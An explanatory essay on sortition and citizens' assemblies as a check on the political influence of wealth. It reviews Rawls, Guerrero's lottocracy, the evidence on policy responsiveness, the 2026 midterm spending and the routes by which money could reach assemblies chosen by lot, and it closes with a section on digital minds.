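# Sortition and citizens' assemblies as protection against the political power of wealth, among humans and digital minds

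## Background: selection by lot, political money and digital minds

Sortition is the practice of choosing office-holders or members of a decision-making body by lottery. Athens filled its Council of 500 and its magistracies this way from 462 to 322 BC, and Florence drew lots for its government and legislative council between 1328 and 1530 (dates from *Sortition*, a Harvard lecture, Procaccia 2025). After the American and French revolutions, "democracy" came to mean elections, and the lottery survived mainly for choosing trial jurors. It has since made a modest return. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, keeps a database of 733 lottery-based deliberative processes held between 1979 and 2023. Most were one-off events, but the number with a permanent place in government rose from 22 in 2020 to 41 in 2023, chiefly at local and regional level.

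Part of the renewed interest in selection by lot comes from worry about money in politics. Candidates for elected office have to campaign, campaigns cost a great deal, and those who pay for them may expect something back. Political theorists call the result capture, meaning that wealthy or powerful interests steer public decisions to their own advantage. People chosen by lot have no campaign to pay for, which removes one major route to capture, though others may remain.

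### Minipublics, citizens' assemblies and lottocracy

A minipublic is any small group chosen at random to stand for the wider public. The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed something similar, a "minipopulus", in 1989, according to newDemocracy's *Forms of Mini-Publics*. Minipublics now include citizens' juries, deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies. Because organisers had used the label loosely, ten academics met in Dublin in 2019 to define it. Their definition, set out in *Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Farrell, Curato and colleagues, 2019), requires members to be as representative a subset of the population as possible and to reach their conclusions after receiving information and discussing it carefully. This excludes ordinary opinion polls, which involve no deliberation, and town hall meetings, which draw whoever is most interested.

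The best-known type is the citizens' assembly, a body of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations or decisions. Recruitment usually takes two steps, a process the OECD calls a civic lottery. Organisers first invite a very large number of people picked at random. Those who accept form the volunteer pool, and a second random draw selects members from it so that the assembly resembles the population. When British Columbia set up an assembly on its voting system in 2004, the provincial government wrote to 23,034 people and 1,715 volunteered, about one in thirteen.

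Once they meet, members read briefings and question expert witnesses. They do much of their work at tables of seven or eight, each with a trained facilitator whose job is to keep the more confident members from dominating the discussion. They may decide by show of hands, by secret ballot, or by agreeing on a text that records their remaining disagreements.

Minipublics differ widely in what happens to their decisions, and specialists disagree about what should happen. Some want minipublics to advise elected politicians, who could still reject the advice. Others would make a recommendation binding if enough members back it. A more radical group would give chambers chosen by lot a permanent share of legislative power. The most radical proposal is lottocracy, which replaces the election of lawmakers altogether with a lottery. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero has worked out the most detailed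 version, with twenty single-issue legislatures of 450 members each, as the reviewer Greene (2026) describes it in *Lottocracy*. The political theorist Hélène Landemore also wants ordinary citizens to take over much of what politicians now do. The boldest claims are about bodies with power to decide, but nearly all the practical experience comes from advisory ones. That experience can be applied to deciding bodies only with care, because people have little reason to corrupt a panel whose report a minister can ignore.

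### The fair value of political liberty

Anyone who claims that the rich have too much political power needs a standard for how much is acceptable. Writers on sortition most readily borrow theirs from the American philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished a liberty from its worth. A liberty is a legally protected opportunity, such as the right to vote or stand for office, and its worth is the use a person can actually make of it, which depends on money, education and much else. Rawls allowed the worth of most liberties to vary. For example, a rich believer can afford more pilgrimages than a poor one, and Rawls saw no injustice in this as long as the underlying economic inequalities leave the worst-off with more means than they would have under any other arrangement.

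Rawls made an exception for the political liberties. In his lecture on the basic liberties (The Tanner Lectures on Human Values website, 2024), he says that these must have their "fair value", meaning that citizens who are "similarly gifted and motivated" should have roughly an equal chance to influence government policy and attain positions of authority, whatever their economic and social class.

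Rawls's wording covers influence as well as office, and a lottery for seats equalises chances of office far more obviously than it equalises influence. Fair value allows unequal influence but rules out differences that follow wealth or class. A citizen who finds politics dull may have less influence than an enthusiast, and a clumsy speaker may have less than a good one.

Rawls singles out politics mainly because the political process has "limited space". One person's prayers do not crowd out another's, but people with greater means can combine and shut those with less out of politics, because there are few offices and a law binds its opponents along with its supporters. He added that politics sets the rules under which all the other inequalities arise. If the process is unfair, just laws are unlikely to follow and unlikely to last. He also thought that a public guarantee that one counts as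 an equal supports self-respect. He explicitly denied that political participation is the highest human activity, and expected most people in a large modern state to care more about other things.

Rawls also considered extending the guarantee to every basic liberty but rejected the idea. If the extension meant equal wealth for all, he thought it irrational because it would ignore efficiency and the needs of social organisation. If it meant a fixed bundle of goods for each person, his other principles already provided one. If it meant giving people what their deepest aims require, the state would owe more to a believer who must build cathedrals than to one who needs only a quiet room, and he called this a recipe for religious conflict.

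The just constitution in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999) has a legislature that voters elect for limited terms and can hold to account. His remedies are public money for political parties, limits on contributions, and property spread widely enough that no small group can dominate. He gives chance only a minor role, in drawing constituency boundaries. Later writers extended his standard to defend lotteries. Scott's *Ensuring Fair Value*, for example, argues that random selection meets that standard better than the elections Rawls assumed. This is a fair use of the idea, since Rawls left the choice of institutions to experience, but he did not make the case for lotteries himself.

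### How wealth gets round an equal vote

Rawls called universal suffrage "an insufficient counterpoise" to private money. Even in an election without fraud where every adult has one equal vote, money has most of its influence before the ballots are counted or after the winners take office, and equal votes don't prevent either.

A serious campaign needs funds, so donors can narrow the field of candidates before anyone votes. In the Rutgers interview *Replacing elections with random selection could free the legislature*, Guerrero points to the disproportionate number of millionaires, lawyers and businesspeople in the US Congress. This suggests that money filters candidates, but doesn't prove it on its own. Lawyers may enjoy politics more than people in other jobs do, and voters may prefer them.

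Wealth can also buy influence through advertising and, more broadly, control of public debate. Two citizens have one vote each, but if one can also pay to put a message in front of a million others, that citizen has a far greater chance of affecting the outcome. Rawls worried especially that where private contributions finance the parties, the measures most needed for a just constitution are seldom properly presented to the public.

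Donors' access to politicians matters after the election, because a party that will need their money again in a few years will listen to them. Rawls expected their pleas to receive "excessive attention". He also described a self-reinforcing process in which poorer citizens see that they have little influence and withdraw from politics. This gives the rich still more influence, and they can then use the law to secure their position.

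In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending, holding that government may not restrict some people's speech to raise the relative voice of others. Rawls called the decision "profoundly dismaying". His main objection was that the justices had concentrated on corruption, when wealthy citizens can control the electoral process without bribery or any other crime. "Shared political convictions and aims suffice," he wrote. If he was right, laws against bribery will never be enough, and it matters a good deal who the lawmakers are and whose outlook they already share. Choosing lawmakers by lot has an obvious attraction here, because few of those chosen would be millionaires.

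How much policy actually follows money is a separate question. Rawls explained how it could happen but conceded that the details belong to political sociology. People also disagree about the remedy. Scott, following Guerrero, holds that capture is inherent in elections, because public financing would not affect endorsements, media coverage or the grooming of candidates, and the state could not regulate those without infringing free speech. The political scientists Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick dispute that these failures are endemic, and anyone who agrees with them has reason to try campaign finance reform before giving up on elections.

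### Five points of influence

Choosing members by lottery removes the campaign, but a group of strangers must still be brought together, learn about a subject and produce a decision that somebody acts on. The OECD claims only that random selection can insulate a process from an "overwhelming influence" of vested interests, which leaves room for a good deal of ordinary influence. Money, skill, time, organisation and other resources can affect a body chosen by lot at five points.

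1. The pool. Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, by Procaccia's figures. People who cannot afford to lose several weekends' wages are less likely to volunteer, unless the organisers pay them enough, and no draw can pick someone who never entered.

2. The draw. An equal lottery among those 1,727 people would have given each a selection probability (the chance of being drawn) of about 6.4 percent. But the organisers also set quotas, meaning required numbers of seats for particular groups, and Procaccia shows that a method which fills the scarcest quotas first would have given the volunteers very unequal chances. One quota concerned how worried people were about climate change. Organisers have little besides a volunteer's own answer to go on there, so a false answer could improve someone's odds.

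3. The agenda and briefing. The French government asked the 150 members of its Citizens' Convention for Climate, in 2019 and 2020, how to cut emissions by 40 percent from 1990 levels in a spirit of social justice. The members had not picked the question. Somebody must also choose the experts, and on contentious subjects Farrell and colleagues regard an advisory group to vet both experts and briefing papers as essential.

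4. The members. A company might offer a member a bribe, or a well-paid job once the term is over. A contributor to a blog on sortition, in Equality by Lot's *A review of Lottocracy in the Journal of Sortition* (2024), suggests secret ballots as a defence, since a briber who cannot check the vote cannot be sure of getting what was paid for. The same contributor sees the hole in it: if the debates are public, lobbyists can reward people for saying the right things.

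5. The aftermath. British Columbia's assembly recommended a new voting system, and the province put it to a referendum in 2005 that required 60 percent support. It got 57.69 percent and failed. Opponents of an assembly's proposal can leave the members entirely alone and spend their money on the referendum campaign, or on the politicians who will decide which recommendations to keep.

How wealthy interests can best influence an assembly depends on its powers. If it only advises, the cheapest approach is usually to defeat its recommendations after it has made them. There is less opportunity to do this when its decisions are final, so its members and their sources of information become much more valuable targets.

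### Digital minds and copies

Writers on sortition have almost always assumed that the citizens in the lottery are human. A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and might have interests or rights of its own. Because nobody agrees on what would give a machine such interests, *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), a study for the research group Rethink Priorities, uses five traits that an observer can check: goals that stay consistent over time, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. A system does not need all five; one with no connection to an outside world might still qualify because of its goals, intelligence and autonomy.

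This test covers only appearances, as Shiller acknowledges, so a system could pass it without feeling anything. Experts disagree about whether such systems would feel anything. In late 2025, Shiller considered digital minds still "largely hypothetical" and thought that existing AI systems could have moral standing only if most mainstream theories are wrong or if the systems satisfy those theories in some way that is hard to see. He nonetheless estimated that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. Even at the low end of that range, a decision to include digital minds in politics or exclude them would affect a large group.

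A copy is a duplicate of a digital mind that can run separately from the original. Copies make it hard to say how many minds there are. Shiller gives the example of one model, on one cluster of chips, that serves as a virtual friend to a hundred people and could be counted as one individual or a hundred. He counts the relationships in his estimates, which is sensible for measuring social impact, but the organizers of a lottery need to know how many tickets to issue. For humans, that number has always been one per body.

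No state gives AI systems political rights, so they cannot vote, stand for office or be summoned to a citizens' assembly. Whether any of them should have these rights is a separate question with its own literature. Political theorists call those entitled to share in ruling a political community the demos. If some digital minds belonged to it, what would a lottery do about differences in wealth and ability between them and everyone else? Rawls's standard gives only partial guidance because it compares citizens who are similarly gifted and motivated, and a mind that can read every submission to an assembly in a minute may have no human counterpart.

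## The argument that a lottery removes campaign money from the choice of lawmakers

Guerrero became interested in lotteries through campaign finance. In a podcast interview with UVA Law (2023), he recalls working in law school with academics who studied election reform, and concluding that most of their remedies would not fix the underlying problem. He thinks voters cannot tell what their representatives are doing, and that people with money exploit this. If he is right, cheaper or cleaner campaigns would leave much of the problem unsolved. He also blames elections for partisan hatred and short-sighted policy, but his argument about capture is the one that concerns wealth.

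### From uninformed voters to captured officials

An election creates a principal-agent problem. Voters (the principals) hire someone (the agent) to act for them, and they control the agent mainly by threatening to hire someone else next time. The threat only works if they know roughly what the agent has been doing. Guerrero points out that most people cannot answer basic questions about the political system, let alone say which bills their representative supported or whether those bills were any good. He doesn't blame them, because they have little time and one vote almost never decides an election, so studying policy gains a voter very little. A critic of Guerrero's book in Boston Review accepts this much, and doubts that many of the magazine's readers could explain unaided how tariffs affect the dollar's status as a reserve currency.

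A representative whom voters cannot monitor is free to serve somebody else. A company that could gain or lose millions from one clause of a pollution law can pay people to watch that clause. According to Guerrero, such interests screen candidates, fund campaigns and influence the news before the election, and can offer the politician a well-paid job after he or she leaves office.

There is good experimental evidence that donors get more access. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. It told a random selection of offices that the visitors were campaign donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available to the donors three to four times as often. The experiment did not test whether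 donations change how lawmakers vote, but the mention of a donation was the only difference between the two groups.

The argument's weakest step is probably the one from voters' ignorance to their helplessness, because voters can use shortcuts. Arthur Lupia's *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994) reports a survey of Californians who had just voted on five complicated ballot measures about car insurance. Those who knew little about the measures, but knew which ones the insurance industry supported, voted much like the well-informed. Guerrero can answer that money can also shape endorsements and news coverage, and that most legislation never gets the publicity those measures had. Both points seem right to me about ordinary lawmaking, though they make capture a matter of degree, worse on obscure subjects than on famous ones.

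### What a lottery removes

A lottery removes the need for voters to choose and dismiss lawmakers, although it leaves them as uninformed as before. Without candidates or campaigns, powerful interests cannot limit who runs for office, and members owe nobody for their seats. Guerrero's essay *The lottocracy* (2014) makes both claims and adds that corruption should be easier to detect. Elected politicians can lawfully accept campaign donations from people who want something, so investigators have to distinguish donations from bribes. A member drawn by lot has no campaign to fund, so almost any payment from an interested party is suspicious.

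Lawmakers chosen by lottery could still receive rewards after leaving office. Guerrero proposes safeguards against this, but the Boston Review critic sees no reason why the same safeguards couldn't apply to elected politicians. This objection is important because it means the safeguards don't count in favor of the lottery. Its advantage has to come from preventing the kinds of capture that only elections make possible.

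Short terms and single-issue bodies also make members a poorer investment. A company that wants a reliable majority in a legislature of 450 people needs 226 votes. If a third of the members leave every year, it loses about 75 of those votes each time and has to win over the replacements. Each member votes on only one policy area, so a member of the water legislature is no use to a bank. A senior member of Congress, by contrast, may serve for decades, vote on everything and lead a committee, and a donor who wins over party leaders may get many other votes too. The weakness of the design is that a water company would know exactly which 450 people to lobby.

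The Boston Review critic objects that if advertising and slanted news can mislead voters, they can mislead the same people before the draw. Guerrero's answer relies on the period of study that members go through before they decide anything. He makes a good point that a member with one of 450 votes, a salary and no other job has a reason to learn about water policy that a voter with one of 150 million votes does not. But members might still learn from people whom money has already influenced.

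### The single-issue legislatures

Guerrero published the first full version of his proposal in a 2014 paper, *Against Elections*. Each legislature would deal with one policy area and have about 300 members on three-year terms, with 100 replaced every year. A commenter discussing the paper at Equality by Lot (2014) quotes its proposal that members consult outsiders on many issues before they legislate. In his interview with Rutgers, Guerrero spoke of 30 such legislatures. The 2024 book has 20, with 450 members each. Both versions add up to 9,000 lawmakers and 3,000 new ones a year, so he has merged policy areas and enlarged the legislatures without changing how many people serve.

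In the later design, as the Boston Review critic describes it, advocacy and citizens' groups put forward proposals, and the 300 members in their second or third year select some for closer study. These members then hear from experts, advocates, stakeholders and community members. Organisers might draw the experts at random from a database, while advocates would qualify through signatures and endorsements. A separate assembly of veteran members supervises this stage. Near the end, any citizen who can spare a week may follow five days of discussion on the final five proposals and take part in a poll, which guides the members. The members then deliberate and vote, and the result becomes law. Greene adds that other assemblies would carry out policy and keep the twenty legislatures from contradicting one another.

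Service is voluntary because Guerrero thinks a state can force people to attend but can't force them to do the job in good faith. He suggests paying at least $100,000 a year, or 1.1 times the person's usual income if that is higher, along with relocation costs and protection for their careers. At the minimum rate, 9,000 members would cost $900 million a year. This is quite cheap for a federal legislature that needs no elections, though the figure leaves out staff and the extra pay for higher earners. A cleaner would get a large raise under this formula, but a surgeon who earns $500,000 would receive $550,000 for the same work. Even with this pay, the sole owner of a small shop may have no business to come back to after three years, while someone living off a trust fund would not have that worry.

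Greene puts a person's lifetime chance of serving in "a lottocratic institution" at roughly 12 percent, which Guerrero compares favourably with the tiny chance of swinging an election. The twenty federal legislatures would give a far lower chance, about 0.07 percent, or one in 1,400, because they would draw only 180,000 people over a 60-year adult life from some 260 million adults. To reach 12 percent, the country would have to draw about 520,000 people a year.

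So the 12 percent must include a very large number of other bodies, presumably mostly state and local ones. That is possible, since the United States has around 90,000 local governments and six new members a year in each would be enough. But lotteries would have to replace elections nearly everywhere, and nearly all of those who served would deal with schools, drains and parking. The chance of helping to write a federal law would still be one in 1,400.

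### Landemore's case against elections as such

Guerrero thinks elections work well in small communities, where people know the issues and can see what an official does, but fail when societies become large and complex. Landemore's main objection to elections, in *Open Democracy* (2020), would apply even in small communities. She argues that voters choose people who stand out, and that money, education, connections and self-confidence all help a person stand out. Elections therefore oversample the wealthy and well connected, even if nobody buys an advertisement and every voter pays attention.

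The idea goes back to the French political theorist Bernard Manin. Zakaras's *Lot and Democratic Representation* summarises his point that free elections treat people equally as voters but unequally as candidates. Landemore's *Politics Without Politicians* (2026) takes the argument to its practical conclusion, in which even shy people who would never run for office have a place in government.

The US Congress looks like the result of such a process. Its median member has more than twelve times the net worth of the median American household, according to figures in Boston Review, and 74 percent of its members are white, compared with 58 percent of the population. A body chosen by lottery would be much more representative if everyone invited accepted. In a body of 450, about 45 members would come from the richest tenth of the population, and the number would be below 30 or above 60 in only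 about two draws out of a hundred.

The skew may not come from the voters. In *Do Voters Dislike Working-Class Candidates?*, Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu (2016) showed people in Argentina, Britain and the United States pairs of invented candidates with randomly varied backgrounds. The respondents were about as willing to vote for a factory worker as for a business owner. Apparently there are few workers in office because so few of them run. This counts against the claim that elections favour the rich by their nature, since parties could recruit different people or pay them to campaign. Landemore can reply that deciding to run is part of any election, and that no country has managed to make running equally easy for everyone. I find that reply reasonable up to a point, but it bases the claim on experience and no longer on the nature of choice.

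Landemore's argument also needs a reason to think that rich lawmakers govern differently. Carnes provides one in *White-Collar Government* (2013), where he found that members of Congress who had held working-class jobs voted further to the left on economic questions than their colleagues did. This fits Rawls's worry that shared convictions can have the same effect as bribes. It also means that public funding of campaigns might satisfy someone worried only about donors but would address much less of Landemore's concern.

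### Whether policy follows the wealthy

Advocates of lotteries often cite *Testing Theories of American Politics*, by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014). Gilens and Page took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in US national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. They estimated what people at the middle of the income distribution wanted, what people at the 90th percentile wanted, and where powerful interest groups stood, then put all three into one statistical model.

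Taken alone, the views of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well. When Gilens and Page also accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the apparent influence of middle-income people fell to almost nothing. A policy change had about an 18 percent chance of adoption when one in five affluent people supported it, and about a 45 percent chance when four in five did. The chance of adoption barely varied with support among average citizens.

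Middle-income and affluent people mostly want the same things. Their preferences correlated at 0.78, so it is hard to tell from any model whose wishes mattered. Omar Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, argued that the model tends to greatly underestimate the influence of the middle. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about nine proposals in ten. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent, a gap too small to suggest an oligarchy.

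Gilens has an answer to this in his earlier book, *Affluence and Influence* (2012). He looked at proposals on which the two groups' support differed by at least ten percentage points, and found that outcomes still followed the strength of affluent support but had no clear relation to the strength of support in the middle. Counting majorities misses this because 51 percent support counts the same as 90 percent. Since most proposals fail, it also records many wins for whichever group preferred no change. However, Gilens's result depends on using a model to separate the effects of two closely related measurements. I think the affluent probably do have more influence, but that the "near zero" estimate for everyone else is too strong.

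Even the strong version would only partly support a lottery. The affluent in these surveys had household incomes of around $146,000 in 2012 dollars, which is typical of many professionals but very few major donors. The data also don't show how influence works, so they can't be used to separate the effect of campaign money from that of lawmakers' own wealth. The evidence also fits awkwardly with Guerrero's own premises. He judges a government by whether it solves problems, and believes that most voters don't understand the problems. If so, a government that ignores the median voter may still be governing well. To show harmful capture, he needs cases where the powerful got a policy that informed ordinary people would have rejected.

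### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

The campaign-finance group OpenSecrets projects total federal spending of $11.9 billion for the 2026 midterm elections, according to International Business Times' *The Midterms Are Set To Cost Nearly $12 Billion* (2026). The 2022 midterms cost $8.9 billion, or about $10.2 billion after inflation. Spending by outside groups rose much faster, by 85 percent, to a projected $3.9 billion. Greenwood's *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (2026) reports that the advertising tracker AdImpact counted more than $12 billion in political advertisements alone, though that figure covers every level of office. About $2.4 billion went on races for the House of Representatives, or $5.5 million per seat.

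Much of the money came from very few donors. The 50 largest donors and organisations gave $2.77 billion, a figure that Xinhua's *How big money is shaping 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (2026) credits to Al Jazeera. Elon Musk alone gave nearly $450 million to groups on the Republican side. A lottery for Congress would leave these donors with no congressional campaigns to fund.

It is less clear what they got for their money. Republican-aligned outside groups spent $360 million more than liberal ones, yet Democrats won several of the most expensive Senate races. According to International Business Times, the five candidates who spent the most were all Democrats, and all of them won. This doesn't prove that their spending worked, because donors like to back candidates who already look likely to win.

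The AI industry's super PACs offer a good test because they were new, rich and focused on a single subject. Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates directly. The industry's super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The larger network, Leading the Future, favors light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, at $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

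The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

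This wealthy industry failed to get what it paid for, at least in the races that people noticed, which is evidence against the simple view that donors choose the winners. This failure also fits the evidence from California that voters can treat an unpopular industry's support as a warning.

I don't think this refutes Guerrero, though. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats. Money can't change the result of such a race, but it can buy the goodwill of a future lawmaker, which is closer to what Kalla and Broockman measured. A large fund may also frighten politicians it never targets, and a list of wins and losses wouldn't show that.

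If a lottery made campaign spending pointless, donors would still have their money and their interests, and they could try to influence the lawmakers chosen by lot. $79 million comes to about $175,000 for each of the 450 members of a single technology legislature.

### Is capture built into elections?

Guerrero's claim that capture is inherent in elections could mean that every electoral system suffers some capture. This is almost certainly true, but it does little to support abolishing elections, because a lottery would suffer some capture too. The claim could also mean that no achievable reform would reduce capture to the level a lottery would have. Guerrero needs this second claim to justify abolishing elections, and it is much harder to establish.

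Landa and Pevnick, Guerrero's best-known opponents on this point, acknowledge in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* (2020) that sortition is attractive at a time when a small economic elite seems to run many democracies. But they doubt that random selection would deliver the improvements its supporters expect. Greene cites their later article, *Should We Be Lottocrats?* (2025), against Guerrero's diagnosis. The dispute matters because most of Guerrero's examples come from the United States, which has unusually expensive campaigns, two dominant parties and courts hostile to spending limits. Anyone who wants to blame elections in general has to look at countries without those features.

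One alternative is party-list voting, in which voters choose a party and each party gets seats in proportion to its votes and fills them from its list. The Boston Review critic expects this to shift attention from personalities to policies, support more than two parties and produce a legislature that looks more like the population. I think it also makes monitoring easier, since voters need to follow only a handful of parties over many years. Guerrero accepts some of these advantages but replies that voters would be just as ignorant, so the parties could still be captured. His reply has some merit, because whoever draws up the list controls who gets in, and a donor would need to influence only a few party officials.

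Voters do seem to have some control, however. Cristina Lafont and Urbinati's *The Lottocratic Mentality*, as the Boston Review critic presents it, stresses that by choosing between parties, people limit what their representatives can do until the next election. Guerrero complains that when power changes hands, policy on abortion, immigration, corporate taxes and the minimum wage swings from one extreme to the other. Such large swings would be hard to explain if money had fully captured both sides. He could reply that capture is worst on issues that get less public attention, such as the details of banking rules. I think he would be right, but that is a narrower claim than the one he started with.

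Public funding addresses the problem of campaign money directly. The abstract of *Against Elections*, which The Living Library reprints, claims that even major and politically unlikely changes to campaign finance and election law "would make little difference". Seattle has tried a version of public funding since 2017, in which the city sends each resident four $25 vouchers to give to local candidates. In *The Effects of Public Campaign Funding*, Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen (2022) compared Seattle with other cities and estimated that the programme raised the number of donors by about 350 percent and the number of candidates by 86 percent. Incumbents also did worse. These are substantial changes in who pays for campaigns and who runs, but nobody has shown that the council's decisions became less friendly to the rich.

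Evidence from Germany is more favourable to Guerrero. Germany has party lists and public money for parties, and private donations play a much smaller part there than in America. Yet Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer (2021), in *Not Just Money*, compared public opinion on policy proposals between 1980 and 2013 with what German governments did, and found that decisions followed the preferences of the better-off much more closely than those of the poor. So these two popular reforms together did not make government equally responsive to rich and poor. But if policy favours the rich even where campaign money is scarce, that money can't be the whole explanation, and a lottery might disappoint people who expect it to work by removing it. The German result fits Landemore's argument better, because educated and well-off people fill the Bundestag too, and a lottery would change who sits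 there.

American reformers also face a legal obstacle that Germans don't. After *Buckley*, the courts kept removing limits on campaign money, and in the summer of 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the caps on party spending coordinated with candidates. Spending by Republican candidates, including coordinated spending, then finished the cycle about 40 percent above its 2024 level, according to figures in Greenwood. Guerrero can fairly say that the reforms his critics prefer are unavailable, but his critics can fairly say the same of his own proposal, which would require rewriting the Constitution.

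In the interview with UVA Law, he calls Congress an "absurd place to start" and suggests trying lotteries first in towns, counties and perhaps states, while watching for problems that might appear only at a larger scale. He regards political systems as a technology that people can improve, and thinks the usual defence of elections, that everything else has been worse, shows only that earlier alternatives were bad. Lever (2023) questions whether he has given democrats enough reason to expect better government from lotteries than from elections. Comparing a town that gave a lottery-selected council real power over its budget with a similar town that had publicly funded elections would give better evidence on that question than another comparison with the US Congress.

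## How money could reach an assembly after its members are drawn

Most critics of lottocracy accept that it would end campaign donations, but they expect the donors to spend the money elsewhere. The philosopher Lachlan Umbers made this argument in his doctoral thesis, *The Institutions of Democracy* (2017), and in an article, *Against Lottocracy* (2018, in print 2021). Landa and Pevnick's version is based on the incentives of the people drawn. The Berkeley philosopher Niko Kolodny went through Guerrero's design stage by stage in a Boston Review essay of 19 August 2025.

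The money would most obviously go to lobbying. In the United States, according to Umbers, corporations and trade associations pay for about 84 percent of interest-group lobbying, and spending on lobbying is five times campaign finance. The second figure probably compares lobbying with what interest groups give directly to candidates. It can't refer to all election spending, because five times the projected cost of the 2026 midterms would be nearly $60 billion, far more than federal lobbyists report. Lobbyists don't need elections to do their work. They might achieve less without donations to help them get meetings, as Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests, though people drawn by lot may also be easier to reach than senators.

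Guerrero and others have proposed safeguards at each stage. A safeguard counts in favour of choosing members by lottery only if an elected legislature couldn't use it equally well.

### Flooding the agenda

An assembly needs proposals before it can decide anything, and in Guerrero's design they come from advocacy and citizens' groups. Kolodny thinks mostly special interests would have the time, money and organisation to write a proposal for a water legislature, or would even know that the legislature existed. An industry that feared stricter rules could submit so many proposals that the strict one got lost, and it would benefit even if none of its own won. If forty proposals arrive and a member spends an hour on each, reading them all takes a working week. Another 160 from industry-funded groups would stretch that to five weeks, and many members would probably rely on summaries written by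 staff.

Kolodny also objects to the open poll near the end of the process. Few people can spare a week for it, so a small organised group could dominate it. Giving 2,000 employees a week's paid leave to take part, at $1,500 each, would cost companies $3 million, which is less than the AI industry's committees spent on one losing Senate candidate in South Carolina.

Organisers could easily repair the poll by drawing its participants by lot and paying them, so that employers could no longer pack it. The flood of proposals is harder to stop. Requiring thousands of signatures for each proposal would reduce the number, but companies can hire people to collect them. A limit on proposals per group would encourage companies to set up more groups.

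Elected legislatures also receive bills drafted by lobbyists, but parties filter them. A party has time for only a few measures, and voters can hold its choices against it. Kolodny imagines a citizen who cares about all twenty of Guerrero's policy areas but can't follow twenty agendas. She would want to support an organisation that shared her general priorities and watched every legislature for her. This would be more or less a political party, and Guerrero thinks parties would matter far less without elections. Elected bodies therefore seem to have the better safeguard on control of the agenda.

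*Addressing the Limitations of Election and Sortition With Jury-Based Deliberative Democracy*, a draft paper its author presented on the blog Equality by Lot, tries to keep this advantage. Elected legislators would propose bills, and juries of 500 to 1,000 people would choose between them. A commenter worried that the legislators could keep popular ideas away from the jury. The author replied that any single legislator could propose a bill, so an industry would have to win over every one of them to suppress an idea. This is a good answer to suppression, but it makes it easier to flood the jury with distracting bills, because an industry would need only one friendly legislator to submit them. The author is willing to require three or four sponsors, which would help a little.

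### Who briefs the members

Guerrero relies on a long period of study to undo the effects of advertising and slanted news. Kolodny replies that money may also have influenced the experts who teach the members. Guerrero would draw these experts at random from a database, which would stop organisers from hand-picking them but would reproduce any bias in the database. If companies had funded 40 percent of the experts in the database, at least half of a panel of ten would be company-funded in about 37 percent of draws. Funding doesn't always change what an expert concludes, and members could allow for it if experts had to disclose who paid them.

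Members would also depend on the staff who plan the sessions and explain the evidence. Kolodny cites a figure that 54 percent of Americans read at a sixth-grade level, roughly that of a twelve-year-old, and doubts that two years of study would equip them to judge expert testimony on a very complex subject. Reading level is a crude measure of judgement. Good staff can put a technical report into plain words, but whoever writes the plain version also decides what to leave out.

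Umbers cites some evidence that novices are easy to influence. Studies find that interest groups gain power in American states that limit how long legislators may serve, generally because newcomers know less and rely on lobbyists for information. The comparison with a lottery is imperfect because term-limited politicians still raise money for campaigns, often for their next office, so lobbyists may have gained some of that power through donations. Members of Guerrero's assemblies would also study a single subject, while state legislators have to vote on every subject.

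Members could learn more if they served longer, but Landa and Pevnick argue that this would reduce one kind of capture while increasing another. Members who leave quickly depend on permanent officials, who know more than they do and can delay an unwelcome policy until its supporters have gone. Those who stay for many years can stand up to the officials, but they also build the knowledge and contacts that make their votes worth buying. This trade-off looks real, but elected politicians face the same two pressures, so it doesn't show that the best available compromise on term length would be worse than an election.

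Some supporters of sortition would let the members run their own proceedings and find their own experts. They think Guerrero invites criticism by assuming that ordinary people can't represent their own interests without guidance, and *A predictable critique of Guerrero's Lottocracy* (2025), a post on Equality by Lot, concedes that Kolodny exploits this assumption effectively. Self-management would take power away from a captured organiser, but 450 newcomers would have to find reliable advice by themselves. The jury proposal also warns that a long-serving body that controls its own rules could interfere with the lottery or raise its members' pay. Under that proposal, juries would appoint the moderators and might also be able to impeach them.

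An elected legislature could adopt most of these protections, including disclosure, balanced panels and outside supervision of staff. Some of its members have also served long enough to recognise the arguments lobbyists often use. An assembly chosen by lottery therefore has no clear advantage when members are briefed, and probably has a modest disadvantage.

### Bribes and later jobs

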